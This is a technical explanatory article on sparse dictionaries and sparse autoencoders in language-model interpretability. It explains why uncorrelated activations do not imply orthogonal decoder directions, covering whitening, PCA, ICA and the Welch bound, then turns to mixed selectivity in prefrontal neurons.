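# Mixed selectivity and overlapping dictionary elements: why uncorrelated activations do not imply orthogonal features in sparse codes

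## Sparse dictionaries, activations and directions

A sparse dictionary is a large set of elements, learned from data so that each data point can be written as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Each data point is a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of a photograph or the activity of a few hundred units inside a language model as it processes a word. Each element is a direction in the same space. Vision researchers used the method in the 1990s to model how the brain might encode images. Since 2023, researchers who study the insides of neural networks have fitted such dictionaries, some with millions of elements, to language models.

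Two lists of numbers are orthogonal when their inner product (multiply matching entries, then add up) is zero. In such a description, the weights of two parts are orthogonal over the data if one part is idle whenever the other is in use. Orthogonal weights do not imply that the directions of the two parts are also orthogonal (at right angles).

### The model

Write x for one data point, a list of n numbers. The model is

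x ≈ Dz + b

D is a matrix with n rows and m columns. Each column d_j is a *dictionary element* (also called an atom, kernel or basis function), a direction in the n-dimensional space of the data. The vector z has one entry per column of D. The entry z_j is the *activation* of latent j on this data point, which is the amount of d_j in the sum x ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m. The offset b is the same for every data point. Researchers usually fix the length of every d_j at 1, because otherwise one could double d_j and halve z_j without changing the sum.

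"Sparse" here means that most entries of z are zero on any given data point. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) illustrates this with a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon. The headline is about tennis, names two players and concerns a championship match. It has nothing to do with cats, algebraic geometry or nearly anything else a large dictionary might have a column for, so those activations are zero.

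These dictionaries are typically *overcomplete*, with more columns than dimensions (m > n), so the same x has many exact descriptions. For example, with the directions (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) in the plane, the point (0.6, 0.8) is one unit of the second direction, or 0.6 of the first plus 0.8 of the third. Sparsity favors the first description because it uses one direction instead of two.

### The sparse autoencoder

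Finding the sparsest z for a given x and D is NP-hard, so nobody knows a fast method that always works. A *sparse autoencoder* replaces the search with a single pass through a small network. Its first half, the encoder, computes

z = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

where W is a grid of learned weights, c is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone. Activations are therefore never negative, and many are exactly zero. The second half, the decoder, is the dictionary itself: it outputs the reconstruction x̂ = Dz + b. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following as small as possible, on average over the data:

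‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared distance between the data point and its reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, is the sum of the activations times a constant λ that the researcher picks. In the example in the plane, both descriptions of (0.6, 0.8) reconstruct it perfectly, but the description with a single latent has a penalty of λ and the other has a penalty of 1.4λ, so training favours the single latent.

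Without the sparsity penalty, there would be little reason to care about individual columns. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that one can often rotate a dense code and reconstruct the data just as well, so no single coordinate need mean anything. Sparsity removes most of this freedom to rotate the code, but if two properties always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone gives no reason to separate them.

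The penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it has the known side effect of pushing activations below their proper values. Some later designs work around this by keeping only the largest few activations on each data point, and others by setting any activation below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder has the same form in all of them.

Researchers fit sparse dictionaries to neural networks because individual neurons are often *polysemantic*, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team, at the AI company Anthropic, recorded the activity of a 512-neuron layer of that model on 8 billion data points and trained sparse autoencoders with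 512 to 131,072 latents on the recordings. They studied one dictionary of 4,096 latents in detail and found its latents much easier to interpret than the neurons.

They could have used a stronger algorithm to find z, but they preferred the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large data sets and partly because a stronger algorithm might recover information that the network itself cannot use. The second reason is plausible because the encoder resembles an ordinary layer of the network, but it rests on argument rather than measurement.

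### Neurons, latents and features

A *neuron* is part of the network under study. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word only for coordinates that the architecture singles out, for instance by applying ReLU to each one separately.

A *latent* is an element of the dictionary, represented by one hidden unit of the autoencoder. It has an activation that varies with the input and a direction that stays the same for every input. The researcher chooses the number of latents. Bricken and colleagues used dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 latents for the same layer of 512 neurons.

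A *feature* is a property of the input, or of what the network represents, whose value can vary between data points, such as whether the text is in French or whether it mentions a dog. Elhage and colleagues found the word hard to define and considered three working definitions without committing to any.

Much of the literature uses "latent" and "feature" interchangeably. Bricken and colleagues call their latents "features", and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents as features that the model uses. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the terms because the research is meant to establish that latents match features. This distinction seems right, given the sizes of recent dictionaries. One dictionary for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million latents, of which only about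 12 million are ever active, and neither number is a count of the model's features.

In *Discretization of continuous input spaces in the hippocampal autoencoder*, Amil, Freire and Verschure (2024) use a sparse autoencoder to model the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. They train it directly on images rather than on another network's activations, so its hidden units are both latents and the model's neurons.

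A neuron can be polysemantic even when the feature directions don't overlap. Suppose a layer of two neurons stores two features along (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

In *superposition*, by contrast, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, along overlapping directions from which the features can still be recovered. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, so some of these directions must overlap. The overlap causes interference, because taking the inner product with one feature's direction to read off that feature also picks up a share of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with that direction.

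Three features in a plane illustrate how this can work. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, each pair has an inner product of −0.5. When only the first feature is active, with value 2, the three readings are 2, −1 and −1, and a ReLU turns them into 2, 0 and 0, the correct values. When all three are equally active, they cancel to zero, and no decoder could distinguish that from all three being absent. So the scheme depends on features rarely being active together.

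Whether overlapping features can be recovered also depends on the decoder. Shi and colleagues consider two binary features stored in a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. If each feature is present independently on 5% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU explains about 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder explains half, however rare the features are. Their definition of superposition therefore requires both that features overlap and that they can be recovered to a stated tolerance.

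### From image codes to language models

The idea that a good dictionary may have overlapping elements predates its use on language models. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field modelled an image as a sum of "not necessarily orthogonal" basis functions and trained 192 of them on small patches of nature photographs. They minimised reconstruction error plus a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. One penalty they tried was the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which sparse autoencoders later used. The learned functions looked like small oriented edges, similar to the patterns that drive simple cells in the visual cortex.

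Olshausen and Field compared their method with principal components analysis, which finds orthogonal directions of greatest variance and gives uncorrelated coefficients. On natural images, principal components analysis produced patterns that resembled almost nothing in the cortex. The researchers also tested their own algorithm on artificial images built from overlapping elements. It recovered those elements, so the overlap it found was a property of the data.

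Their follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), considered the case of more basis functions than dimensions. In *Learning Overcomplete Representations* (2000), Lewicki and Sejnowski gave a probabilistic method for learning such a dictionary from data, where earlier work had mostly started from a fixed one. In a 1997 precursor, they assumed that the coefficients follow a Laplacian distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero. Taking the logarithm of this distribution gives the ‖z‖₁ penalty again.

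Bricken and colleagues applied the approach to a language model in 2023, and dictionaries then grew quickly, reaching 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4. Work in 2026 has moved on to comparing and sharing dictionaries. Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of nine sizes on two text-embedding models to see which latents persist as the dictionary grows. *SharedSAE* (2026) fits a single dictionary to several language models.

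### Two tables of inner products

We can compare any two latents in a dictionary by their activations or by their directions. Comparing all pairs gives an m × m matrix in each case, where m is the number of latents.

The matrix Z contains the activations on all the data points, with one row per data point and one column per latent. ZᵀZ contains the inner product of every pair of columns of Z. For a dictionary D, DᵀD contains the inner product of every pair of directions. Since the directions have length 1, these inner products are cosines, which are 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, and −1 for opposite ones.

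In an example with two latents and three data points, the first latent has direction (1, 0) and activations 2, 0 and 1. The second has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activations 1, 3 and 0.

| | ZᵀZ | DᵀD |
|---|---|---|
| Needed to compute it | activations on a data set | decoder weights only |
| Entry for the two latents | 2·1 + 0·3 + 1·0 = 2 | 1·0.6 + 0·0.8 = 0.6 |
| Divided by the two lengths | 2 / √(5·10) ≈ 0.28 | 0.6 |
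| Meaning of a zero | the latents are never active together | the directions are perpendicular |

*Pearson correlation* differs from the 0.28 above because it first subtracts each latent's average (1 and 4/3 here). For the same three data points, it is about −0.65. The inner product is positive because both latents are active on the first data point, but the correlation is negative because one latent tends to be high where the other is low. "Orthogonal activity" and "uncorrelated activity" are therefore different conditions, although authors often use the terms interchangeably.

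The direction table takes little compute, which helps to explain its popularity. However, *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) notes that a cosine between decoder columns does not test whether the two latents are active on the same tokens (words or pieces of words). The table also describes the dictionary's directions, which may differ from the model's true feature directions. In toy models, Elhage and colleagues could inspect the corresponding table for the true directions because they had supplied the features themselves. For a trained language model, DᵀD is a substitute for that table, and its accuracy depends on how well the dictionary captures the model's features.

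Some overlap in DᵀD is unavoidable when a dictionary has more unit directions than dimensions. The Welch bound gives the smallest value that the largest overlap between two directions can take. For 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, it is about 0.04. A cosine of a few hundredths therefore needs no explanation in a dictionary of that size, but a cosine of 0.6 does.

Uncorrelated activations do not imply orthogonal directions, although in principal component analysis both ZᵀZ and DᵀD are zero off the diagonal. Amil and colleagues replaced the usual sparsity penalty with one that pushes ZᵀZ towards the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere). The resulting activations were highly uncorrelated, but the decoder directions overlapped. When they trained the same autoencoder without the penalty, the directions were orthogonal. They took the overlap as a sign of mixed selectivity,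 which in neuroscience means that a neuron's response depends on more than one variable. That conclusion needs evidence beyond the two matrices, because Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that similarity of activations and similarity of directions do not constrain each other, even in a dictionary that reconstructs its data perfectly.

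## Why uncorrelated activations leave the directions free to overlap

The covariance of the data depends on both a dictionary's activations and its directions. When the activations are uncorrelated, the covariance determines the directions only up to a rotation, and most rotations give directions that overlap.

### The covariance identity

The *covariance* of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the Pearson correlation, so the covariance is zero exactly when the correlation is. For a data point x with n entries, Cov(x) is the n × n matrix of covariances between all pairs of entries, with the variances on the diagonal.

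Suppose a dictionary reconstructs the data exactly, so that x = Dz + b. Taking averages gives x̄ = Dz̄ + b, and subtracting one equation from the other gives x − x̄ = D(z − z̄), without the offset b. Cov(x) is the average of (x − x̄)(x − x̄)ᵀ, and D is the same for every data point, so

Cov(x) = D Cov(z) Dᵀ

In practice there is some reconstruction error, which adds further terms on the right.

Now let the activations be uncorrelated. We can give each a variance of 1 by dividing it by its standard deviation and lengthening its dictionary element to match, which changes neither the correlations nor the cosines. Cov(z) is then the identity matrix I. Writing Σ for Cov(x), we get

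Σ = DDᵀ

Many dictionaries satisfy this equation. Let Σ^(1/2) be the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and let R be any rotation or reflection, meaning a square matrix with RRᵀ = I. If D = Σ^(1/2)R, then DDᵀ = Σ^(1/2)RRᵀΣ^(1/2) = Σ. Each such dictionary reconstructs the data perfectly from the uncorrelated activations z = D⁻¹(x − b), so reconstruction error and activation correlations give no basis for choosing among them.

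Statisticians know this freedom from *whitening*, a linear transformation that turns data into uncorrelated variables of variance 1. *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation* (Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer, 2015) shows that following any whitening transformation with a rotation gives another, so there are infinitely many. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n − 1)/2 free angles, which is one in a plane and 294,528 in 768 dimensions.

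Analysts sometimes use this freedom to make their results easier to read. *“Reverse engineering” research portfolio synergies and tradeoffs from domain expertise* applies a varimax rotation to factors describing sectors of the economy, which makes the entries of D as sparse as possible. One rotated factor mainly represents biotechnology and healthcare, and the paper suggests calling it "pharmaceutical". The unrotated factors explain the correlations in the data equally well, so the justification for that label is readability.

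### An example with two directions

Let the true directions be d₁ = (1, 0) and d₂ = (0.6, 0.8), with independent activations of variance 1. The cosine between the directions is 0.6. The first coordinate of the data is z₁ + 0.6z₂, with variance 1 + 0.36 = 1.36. The second is 0.8z₂, with variance 0.64, and the covariance of the two is 0.6 · 0.8 = 0.48. So

Σ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]]

As R varies, the cosine between the two columns of Σ^(1/2)R takes every value from −0.6 to 0.6, while the activations stay uncorrelated. The table lists three such dictionaries and a fourth made up of the coordinate axes. All four reconstruct the data exactly.

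| Dictionary | Directions | Cosine between directions | Correlation between activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that generated the data | (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Symmetric whitening (R = I) | (0.98, 0.22) and (0.32, 0.95) | 0.51 | 0 |
| Principal component analysis | (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, −0.89) | 0 | 0 |
| Coordinate axes | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 0.51 |

Kessy and colleagues prove that, of all whitening methods, symmetric whitening minimizes the average squared distance between the original variables and the whitened ones. Staying close to the original data is a sensible goal for preprocessing, but it gives no reason to expect the method to recover the true directions.

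Another standard method, Cholesky whitening, recovers d₁ and d₂ exactly, but only by coincidence. It always places one direction along the first coordinate axis, which is where d₁ lies in this example. If we rotated the whole example by 20 degrees, the method would return the wrong directions.

Orthogonal directions do not imply uncorrelated activations either. The coordinate axes are perpendicular, but their activations are the two coordinates of x, whose correlation is 0.48/√(1.36 · 0.64) ≈ 0.51.

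### Principal component analysis as the exception

Principal component analysis (PCA) gives both orthogonal directions and uncorrelated activations. When the variances along its directions all differ, no other dictionary has both properties.

To prove this, suppose that the columns of D are perpendicular and have length 1, and that Cov(z) is diagonal with entries λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The covariance identity then gives Σ = D Cov(z) Dᵀ. Multiplying both sides by d_j leaves only one term on the right, because d_j is perpendicular to every other column:

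Σd_j = λ_j d_j

So every d_j is an eigenvector of Σ, a direction that Σ stretches without turning. When the eigenvalues λ_j are distinct, Σ has only one set of eigenvectors of length 1, apart from their signs and order, and these are the principal components. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009), in *Natural Image Coding in V1*, likewise state that PCA is the only linear decorrelation that preserves distances if the variances all differ. If two eigenvalues are equal, the data have the same variance in every direction in the plane spanned by their eigenvectors, so any two perpendicular directions in that plane can serve as principal components.

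In the example, the eigenvalues are 1.6 and 0.4, with eigenvectors (2, 1)/√5 and (1, −2)/√5. Neither of these generated the data. The first points halfway between d₁ and d₂, and the second points along their difference. After scaling to variance 1, the PCA activations are

(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

In this case, the activations of the orthogonal directions each depend equally on both of the original activations, while the activations of the overlapping directions each follow a single source.

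PCA can provide at most n directions in an n-dimensional space. With more than n latents, a linear encoder cannot produce activations that all vary and are all uncorrelated, because each activation is a linear combination of the same n numbers. A nonlinear encoder, such as one with a ReLU, can produce such activations.

The covariance is even less informative for such dictionaries. For three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, with uncorrelated activations of variance 1, Σ is 1.5 times the identity. The data then have the same variance in every direction, so PCA cannot single out any of them.

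### How independence and sparsity select directions

Choosing between rotations requires a stronger assumption than zero correlation. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that the activations are statistically independent, so that knowing one gives no information about the others. De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle explain that this assumption removes the rotational freedom that decorrelation leaves.

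The standard illustration, which opens Hyvärinen and Oja's *Independent Component Analysis* (2000), is a room with two people speaking and two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, with weights that depend on its distances from the speakers. A speaker's direction is the pair of weights with which the two microphones pick up that speaker's voice. If no weight is negative, the two directions can be perpendicular only if neither microphone picks up both speakers. The voices can be completely independent wherever the microphones stand. In a numerical example, Hyvärinen and Oja mix two independent signals along the directions (2, 2) and (3, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.89.

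ICA selects the rotation whose activations are furthest from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, because a sum of independent quantities is usually closer to Gaussian than its parts. One measure of this distance is excess kurtosis, which is zero for a Gaussian. If z₁ and z₂ have the same excess kurtosis, each PCA activation in the example has half of it, so ICA would return d₁ and d₂ rather than the PCA directions.

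The method fails if the activations are Gaussian, because every rotation then produces the same distribution of data. No algorithm could recover the true directions, however much data it had.

Many ICA algorithms whiten the data first, which makes the true directions orthogonal. In the example, whitening with Σ^(−1/2) moves d₁ to (3, −1)/√10 and d₂ to the perpendicular direction (1, 3)/√10. The cosine of 0.6 therefore depends on the units and axes used to record the data. It is still meaningful, because a neural network's next layer operates on the original coordinates, but it does not alone describe how the activations are related.

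Sparse coding selects directions through the sparsity penalty. *Structured sparsity through convex optimization* (2011) treats sparse coding as an extension of one view of PCA, which seeks elements that can reconstruct every data point with little error. Once this search includes a sparsity condition, the usual formulations no longer require orthogonal elements.

To see why overlap can lower the penalty, suppose each of the two latents in the example equals 10/3 on a tenth of inputs and zero otherwise, independently of the other. Each variance is still 1, so Σ is unchanged. The offset is zero, and the penalty is the sum of the absolute values of the activations.

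- When one latent is active, the original dictionary uses one direction, while PCA needs both of its directions. Its penalty is 1.34 times as high.
- When both are active, the data point lies along (2, 1), so PCA needs only one direction. Its penalty is 0.89 times that of the original dictionary.

The latents are active together on only 1% of inputs, and the penalty averaged over all inputs is about 30% higher for PCA than for the overlapping directions. PCA would have the lower penalty if each latent were active on more than about three quarters of inputs, so the preference for the overlapping directions depends on the activations being sparse. The penalty itself can also influence the angles between directions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that these angles must satisfy in an optimal dictionary.

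Eichhorn and colleagues measured how strongly real data favour one rotation over another, using about 40,000 small patches from photographs of natural scenes. They compared how much the ICA rotation and a random rotation each reduced the statistical dependence between activations. Most of the reduction came from whitening alone. The ICA rotation removed only 3.2% more dependence than the random rotation for colour images and 2.4% more for grey ones. A simple model that ignored the rotation also fitted the data better than the ICA model.

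ICA nevertheless repeatedly finds small oriented edges in natural images, so the best rotation is not arbitrary. But dictionaries with quite different cosines can score almost as well on the measure ICA optimizes. These results concern image patches and complete sets of directions, so they do not show how firmly a language model's activations would determine a much larger dictionary.

Proofs that training a sparse autoencoder recovers the underlying directions require assumptions about how the data were generated. In some cases that Shi and colleagues review, the features must be very sparse for recovery to work.

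### Orthogonal, uncorrelated, independent and never co-active

The activations of two latents can be orthogonal, uncorrelated, independent, or never co-active. The table defines these four relations, where E is the average over the data.

| Relation | Definition | Consequence when activations are never negative |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | E[z₁z₂] = 0 | the latents are never active together |
| Uncorrelated | E[z₁z₂] = E[z₁]E[z₂] | the latents are sometimes active together, unless one is never active |
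| Independent | z₁ gives no information about z₂ | the latents are also uncorrelated |
| Never co-active | z₁ or z₂ is zero on every data point | the correlation is negative, unless one is never active |

If at least one of two latents has an average activation of zero, their activations are orthogonal exactly when they are uncorrelated. The activations of a sparse autoencoder are never negative, so every latent that is ever active has a positive average, and the activations of two such latents cannot be both orthogonal and uncorrelated.

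Suppose two latents each have the value 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest, and are never active on the same input. The inner product of their activations is 0. Their covariance is 0 − 0.1 · 0.1 = −0.01, each variance is 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09, and the correlation is −0.01/0.09 ≈ −0.11. The correlation is negative because whenever one latent is active, the other is inactive.

If the same latents were independent, they would both be active on 1% of inputs. Their correlation would be 0, but the cosine between their lists of activations would be 0.1. A penalty that pushes ZᵀZ towards the identity, like the one Amil and colleagues used, therefore discourages even the co-activation that independent latents would show by chance.

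For rarer latents, the difference almost disappears. If two latents each have the value 1 on one input in a thousand, and never together, their correlation is about −0.001. If they were independent, they would be active together on one input in a million. A correlation close to zero fits both cases, and telling them apart would require a very large data set.

Uncorrelated latents can also be strongly dependent. Hyvärinen and Oja give the example of a pair of variables that takes the values (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally often. Their correlation is zero, but they are not independent, because if the first is 1, the second must be 0. They are also never active together, and their correlation can still be zero only because they take both signs. Adding 1 to every value makes them non-negative and leaves the correlation at zero, but both are then active in half of the cases.

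None of the four relations involves D, so two latents that satisfy any of them can have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6.

### Dictionary elements as averages of inputs

A sparse autoencoder learns its directions from the data. For latents that are never active together, we can calculate the best directions exactly, and they are orthogonal only if the inputs are suitably different. Exclusive activations alone therefore don't lead training towards orthogonal directions.

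Take a linear decoder with no offset, and hold the activations fixed. Write xᵢ for data point i and zᵢⱼ for the activation of latent j on it. At most one latent is active on each data point, so the total squared error splits into a separate sum for each latent, plus a constant for the inputs on which no latent is active. For latent j the sum is

Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − zᵢⱼ d_j‖²

where Σᵢ adds over the inputs that activate latent j. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to d_j is zero, which gives Σᵢ zᵢⱼ(xᵢ − zᵢⱼ d_j) = 0, and therefore

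d_j = Σᵢ zᵢⱼ xᵢ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ²

The best element points in the same direction as the mean of the inputs that activate the latent, weighted by how strongly each input activates it. If the activation is always 0 or 1, the element is exactly that mean. Requiring the element to have length 1 does not change its direction.

When latents can be active together, each element must also allow for what the others contribute. Dorrell gives a formula for the best dictionary in this general case, with an offset and a penalty on the lengths of the elements. Without the offset and the penalty, the formula becomes

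D = XᵀZ(ZᵀZ)⁻¹

where X has one data point per row. The inverse of ZᵀZ makes the allowance for the other latents. When no two latents are ever active together, ZᵀZ is diagonal, its inverse only rescales the columns, and the result is again the weighted mean.

The overlap between two such elements therefore depends on how similar the average inputs of the two latents are. Making the activations more exclusive does not make those inputs less alike. For example, one latent might be active on tennis headlines and another on golf headlines, with both never active on the same headline. But if the network's representations of all sports headlines have a component in common, the average inputs of both latents will contain it.

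Two latents that are never active together can still have dictionary elements with a cosine of 0.8. Suppose one latent is active only on the input s + u and the other only on s + v, where s is the part that the inputs share. Let s have length 2, u and v have length 1, and all three be perpendicular. Without an offset, the best elements point along s + u and s + v. These two vectors have inner product 4 and length √5, so their cosine is 4/5.

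If the decoder offset equals s, the elements only have to supply u and v, which are perpendicular, so this overlap disappears. But when these are the only two inputs, the dictionary can reconstruct both perfectly with any offset, because each latent can supply the difference between its own input and the offset. If the offset is the average of the two inputs, the elements point in opposite directions, with a cosine of −1. The same two inputs can therefore give a cosine of 0.8, 0 or −1, depending only on the offset.

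With more latents, the average becomes a better choice of offset. If N equally common inputs share s and each adds its own perpendicular part of the same length, subtracting the average leaves a cosine of −1/(N − 1) between any two elements, or about −0.01 for 100 inputs. So an offset near the average of the data can remove a component that all inputs share, but not one that only some share, because the offset is the same for every data point. If only sports headlines contained s, subtracting it everywhere would help with those headlines but introduce an error into all the others.

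### How much overlap is unavoidable

The Welch bound on the largest overlap in an overcomplete dictionary follows from the eigenvalues of DᵀD.

The matrix DᵀD has m ones on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to m. At most n of them are non-zero, because the directions lie in n dimensions. The squares of all the entries of DᵀD add up to the same total as the squares of its eigenvalues. This total is smallest when the n eigenvalues are equal, at m/n each, which makes it m²/n. Subtracting the ones on the diagonal leaves at least m²/n − m for the squared cosines between different elements. There are m(m − 1) such entries, and the largest must be at least as big as their average. So

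largest |cosine| ≥ √((m − n) / (n(m − 1)))

The bound is zero for two directions in a plane, so a lack of room does not explain the cosine of 0.6 between d₁ and d₂. The bound is 0.5 for three directions in a plane, which directions 120 degrees apart achieve. It is only about 0.036 for 24,576 elements in 768 dimensions.

The bound describes the best possible arrangement, and a real dictionary may fall well short of it. Random directions are a more realistic comparison. In 768 dimensions, a typical cosine between two random directions is also about 0.036 in size. But 24,576 elements form about 302 million pairs, and the largest cosine among that many random pairs would be around 0.21. Choosing the directions carefully would avoid most of this overlap. As Shi and colleagues note, for any fixed tolerance, the number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit into a space grows exponentially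 with its dimension.

Crowding therefore cannot explain a cosine of 0.6 or 0.8 in such a dictionary, provided that the data vary in all 768 dimensions. If they varied in only 100, the elements of a best-fitting dictionary would also lie in those 100 dimensions. The Welch bound would rise to 0.10, and the largest cosine among random directions to about 0.55. A cosine of 0.6 would then be weak evidence against crowding if it were the highest found among all 302 million pairs, but it would still be surprising for two latents chosen in advance.

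## Mixed selectivity in neuroscience

Amil and colleagues inferred mixed selectivity from overlapping directions, but the term describes how neurons respond. For example, a neuron's activity may depend on both the object an animal sees and the task it is performing. Such neurons are common in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. Training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal neurons. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) point out in *Why neurons mix* that if each neuron had only one role, the monkey would run out of neurons after two or three tasks. They also argue that mixing lets a simple downstream circuit compute many more functions of the same variables.

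### Pure, linear mixed and nonlinear mixed selectivity

Suppose a neuron's average firing rate r depends on two variables, a and b, each of which is 0 or 1. The neuron has *pure selectivity* if only one of them affects the rate. It has *linear mixed selectivity* if both do and their effects simply add up. It has *nonlinear mixed selectivity* if the effect of one variable depends on the value of the other. The quantity that detects this is the *interaction*:

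r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0)

This is the effect of a when b is 1, minus the effect of a when b is 0. The table gives the firing rates of four invented neurons in spikes per second.

| Neuron | Neither | a only | b only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 5 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Linear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Nonlinear mixed | 5 | 15 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Nonlinear mixed (exclusive-or) | 5 | 20 | 20 | 5 | −30 |

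The last neuron follows the *exclusive-or* of a and b, which is true when exactly one of them is 1. Its average rate is 12.5 whether a is 0 or 1, and the same holds for b. A researcher who looked at one variable at a time would conclude that the neuron responds to neither.

Firing rates vary from trial to trial, so the interaction measured in a recording is never exactly zero. The usual test for an interaction is a two-way *analysis of variance*. It divides the variation in firing rate into parts due to a, b, their interaction and noise, and tests whether each of the first three is larger than noise alone would produce. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2022) classifies a neuron as having nonlinear mixed selectivity if the interaction is significant. If it isn't, the neuron has linear mixed selectivity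 when both variables have a significant effect, and pure (or "classic") selectivity when only one does. *Compositionality of social gaze in the prefrontal-amygdala circuits* uses regression in much the same way, comparing a model that adds the two effects with one that also has an interaction term.

Neurons that pass the test can behave quite differently. A neuron that fires for only one combination of properties would pass, but so would one that responds to many combinations in a seemingly random pattern (Taylor and Xu, 2024, *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category*).

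The result also depends on the scale of measurement. If a doubles a neuron's rate and b triples it, the rates for neither, a alone, b alone and both might be 5, 10, 15 and 30, with an interaction of 10. Taking logarithms turns the multiplications into additions, and the interaction disappears. A threshold can also create an interaction. If a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) equals the product ab, even though its input is a sum.

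### Why a product makes exclusive-or available

The argument for nonlinear mixing concerns what a *linear readout* can do with a population of neurons. A linear readout is a unit that fires if a weighted sum of the neurons' rates exceeds a threshold θ. Fusi and colleagues choose it as a conservative standard because a single artificial neuron can implement it.

Let one neuron respond to a alone and another to b alone, with rates r₁ = a and r₂ = b. The four conditions are then the corners of a square: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them into "fire" and "don't fire", and a linear readout can produce 14:

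- Two treat all four conditions alike.
- Four follow a, b or the opposite of one of them.
- Eight separate one corner from the other three.

The remaining two classifications are exclusive-or and its opposite. For exclusive-or, the readout must fire at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ, and therefore w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. It must not fire at (0, 0), so θ ≥ 0. Then 2θ ≥ θ, which gives w₁ + w₂ > θ. But the readout must not fire at (1, 1) either, which requires w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ. No weights satisfy all these conditions. The same argument with the inequalities reversed rules out the opposite classification.

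A third neuron that mixes linearly doesn't help. If r₃ = a + b, every condition satisfies r₃ = r₁ + r₂, so the four points still lie in a plane, and any readout that uses r₃ could have used r₁ and r₂ instead.

If the third neuron responds to the product, r₃ = ab, the points become (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 1). These are the corners of a tetrahedron, and no plane contains all four. The readout r₁ + r₂ − 2r₃ now gives 0, 1, 1 and 0, which is exclusive-or. All 16 classifications are available, because one can write any function f of a and b as

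f(a,b) = f(0,0) + [f(1,0) − f(0,0)]a + [f(0,1) − f(0,0)]b + [f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0)]ab

The last bracket is the interaction. Neurons without interactions can supply the first three terms but not the fourth.

The product neuron makes ab available to a readout that could not compute it from a and b. It adds no information, since a and b already determine ab. A downstream circuit with its own nonlinear step could compute the product itself, so the benefit depends on the readout being simple.

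The gap in dimension between pure and nonlinear mixed selectivity widens as the variables take more values. Fusi and colleagues define the dimension of a set of responses as the number of axes needed to locate all the points, and in their formulas they add one for the offset from the origin. The square then has dimension 3 and the tetrahedron 4. With two variables of k values each, neurons with pure selectivity reach at most 2k − 1 dimensions, while nonlinear mixing can reach k², one for each condition. For k = 10, these are 19 and 100.

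High dimensionality also requires neurons that differ from one another. A thousand copies of the product neuron together add only one dimension. Neurons with random input weights and a nonlinear response are a simple way to get this variety, and the wiring of the fruit fly's olfactory system suggests that it may use such neurons.

### The prefrontal recordings of Rigotti and colleagues

The best-known evidence comes from a 2013 analysis by Rigotti and colleagues. Each of two monkeys saw two objects one after the other and had to remember the objects and their order. In the recognition task, the monkey then saw a second sequence and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall task, the monkey then saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The first object was one of four and the second was one of the remaining three, so the two tasks gave 4 ×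 3 × 2 = 24 conditions.

The data came from 237 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. Many showed nonlinear mixed selectivity. One neuron responded to a particular object when it came first, and responded more strongly in the recognition task. Another responded to two of the objects when they came second, but only in the recall task and only when one particular object had come first.

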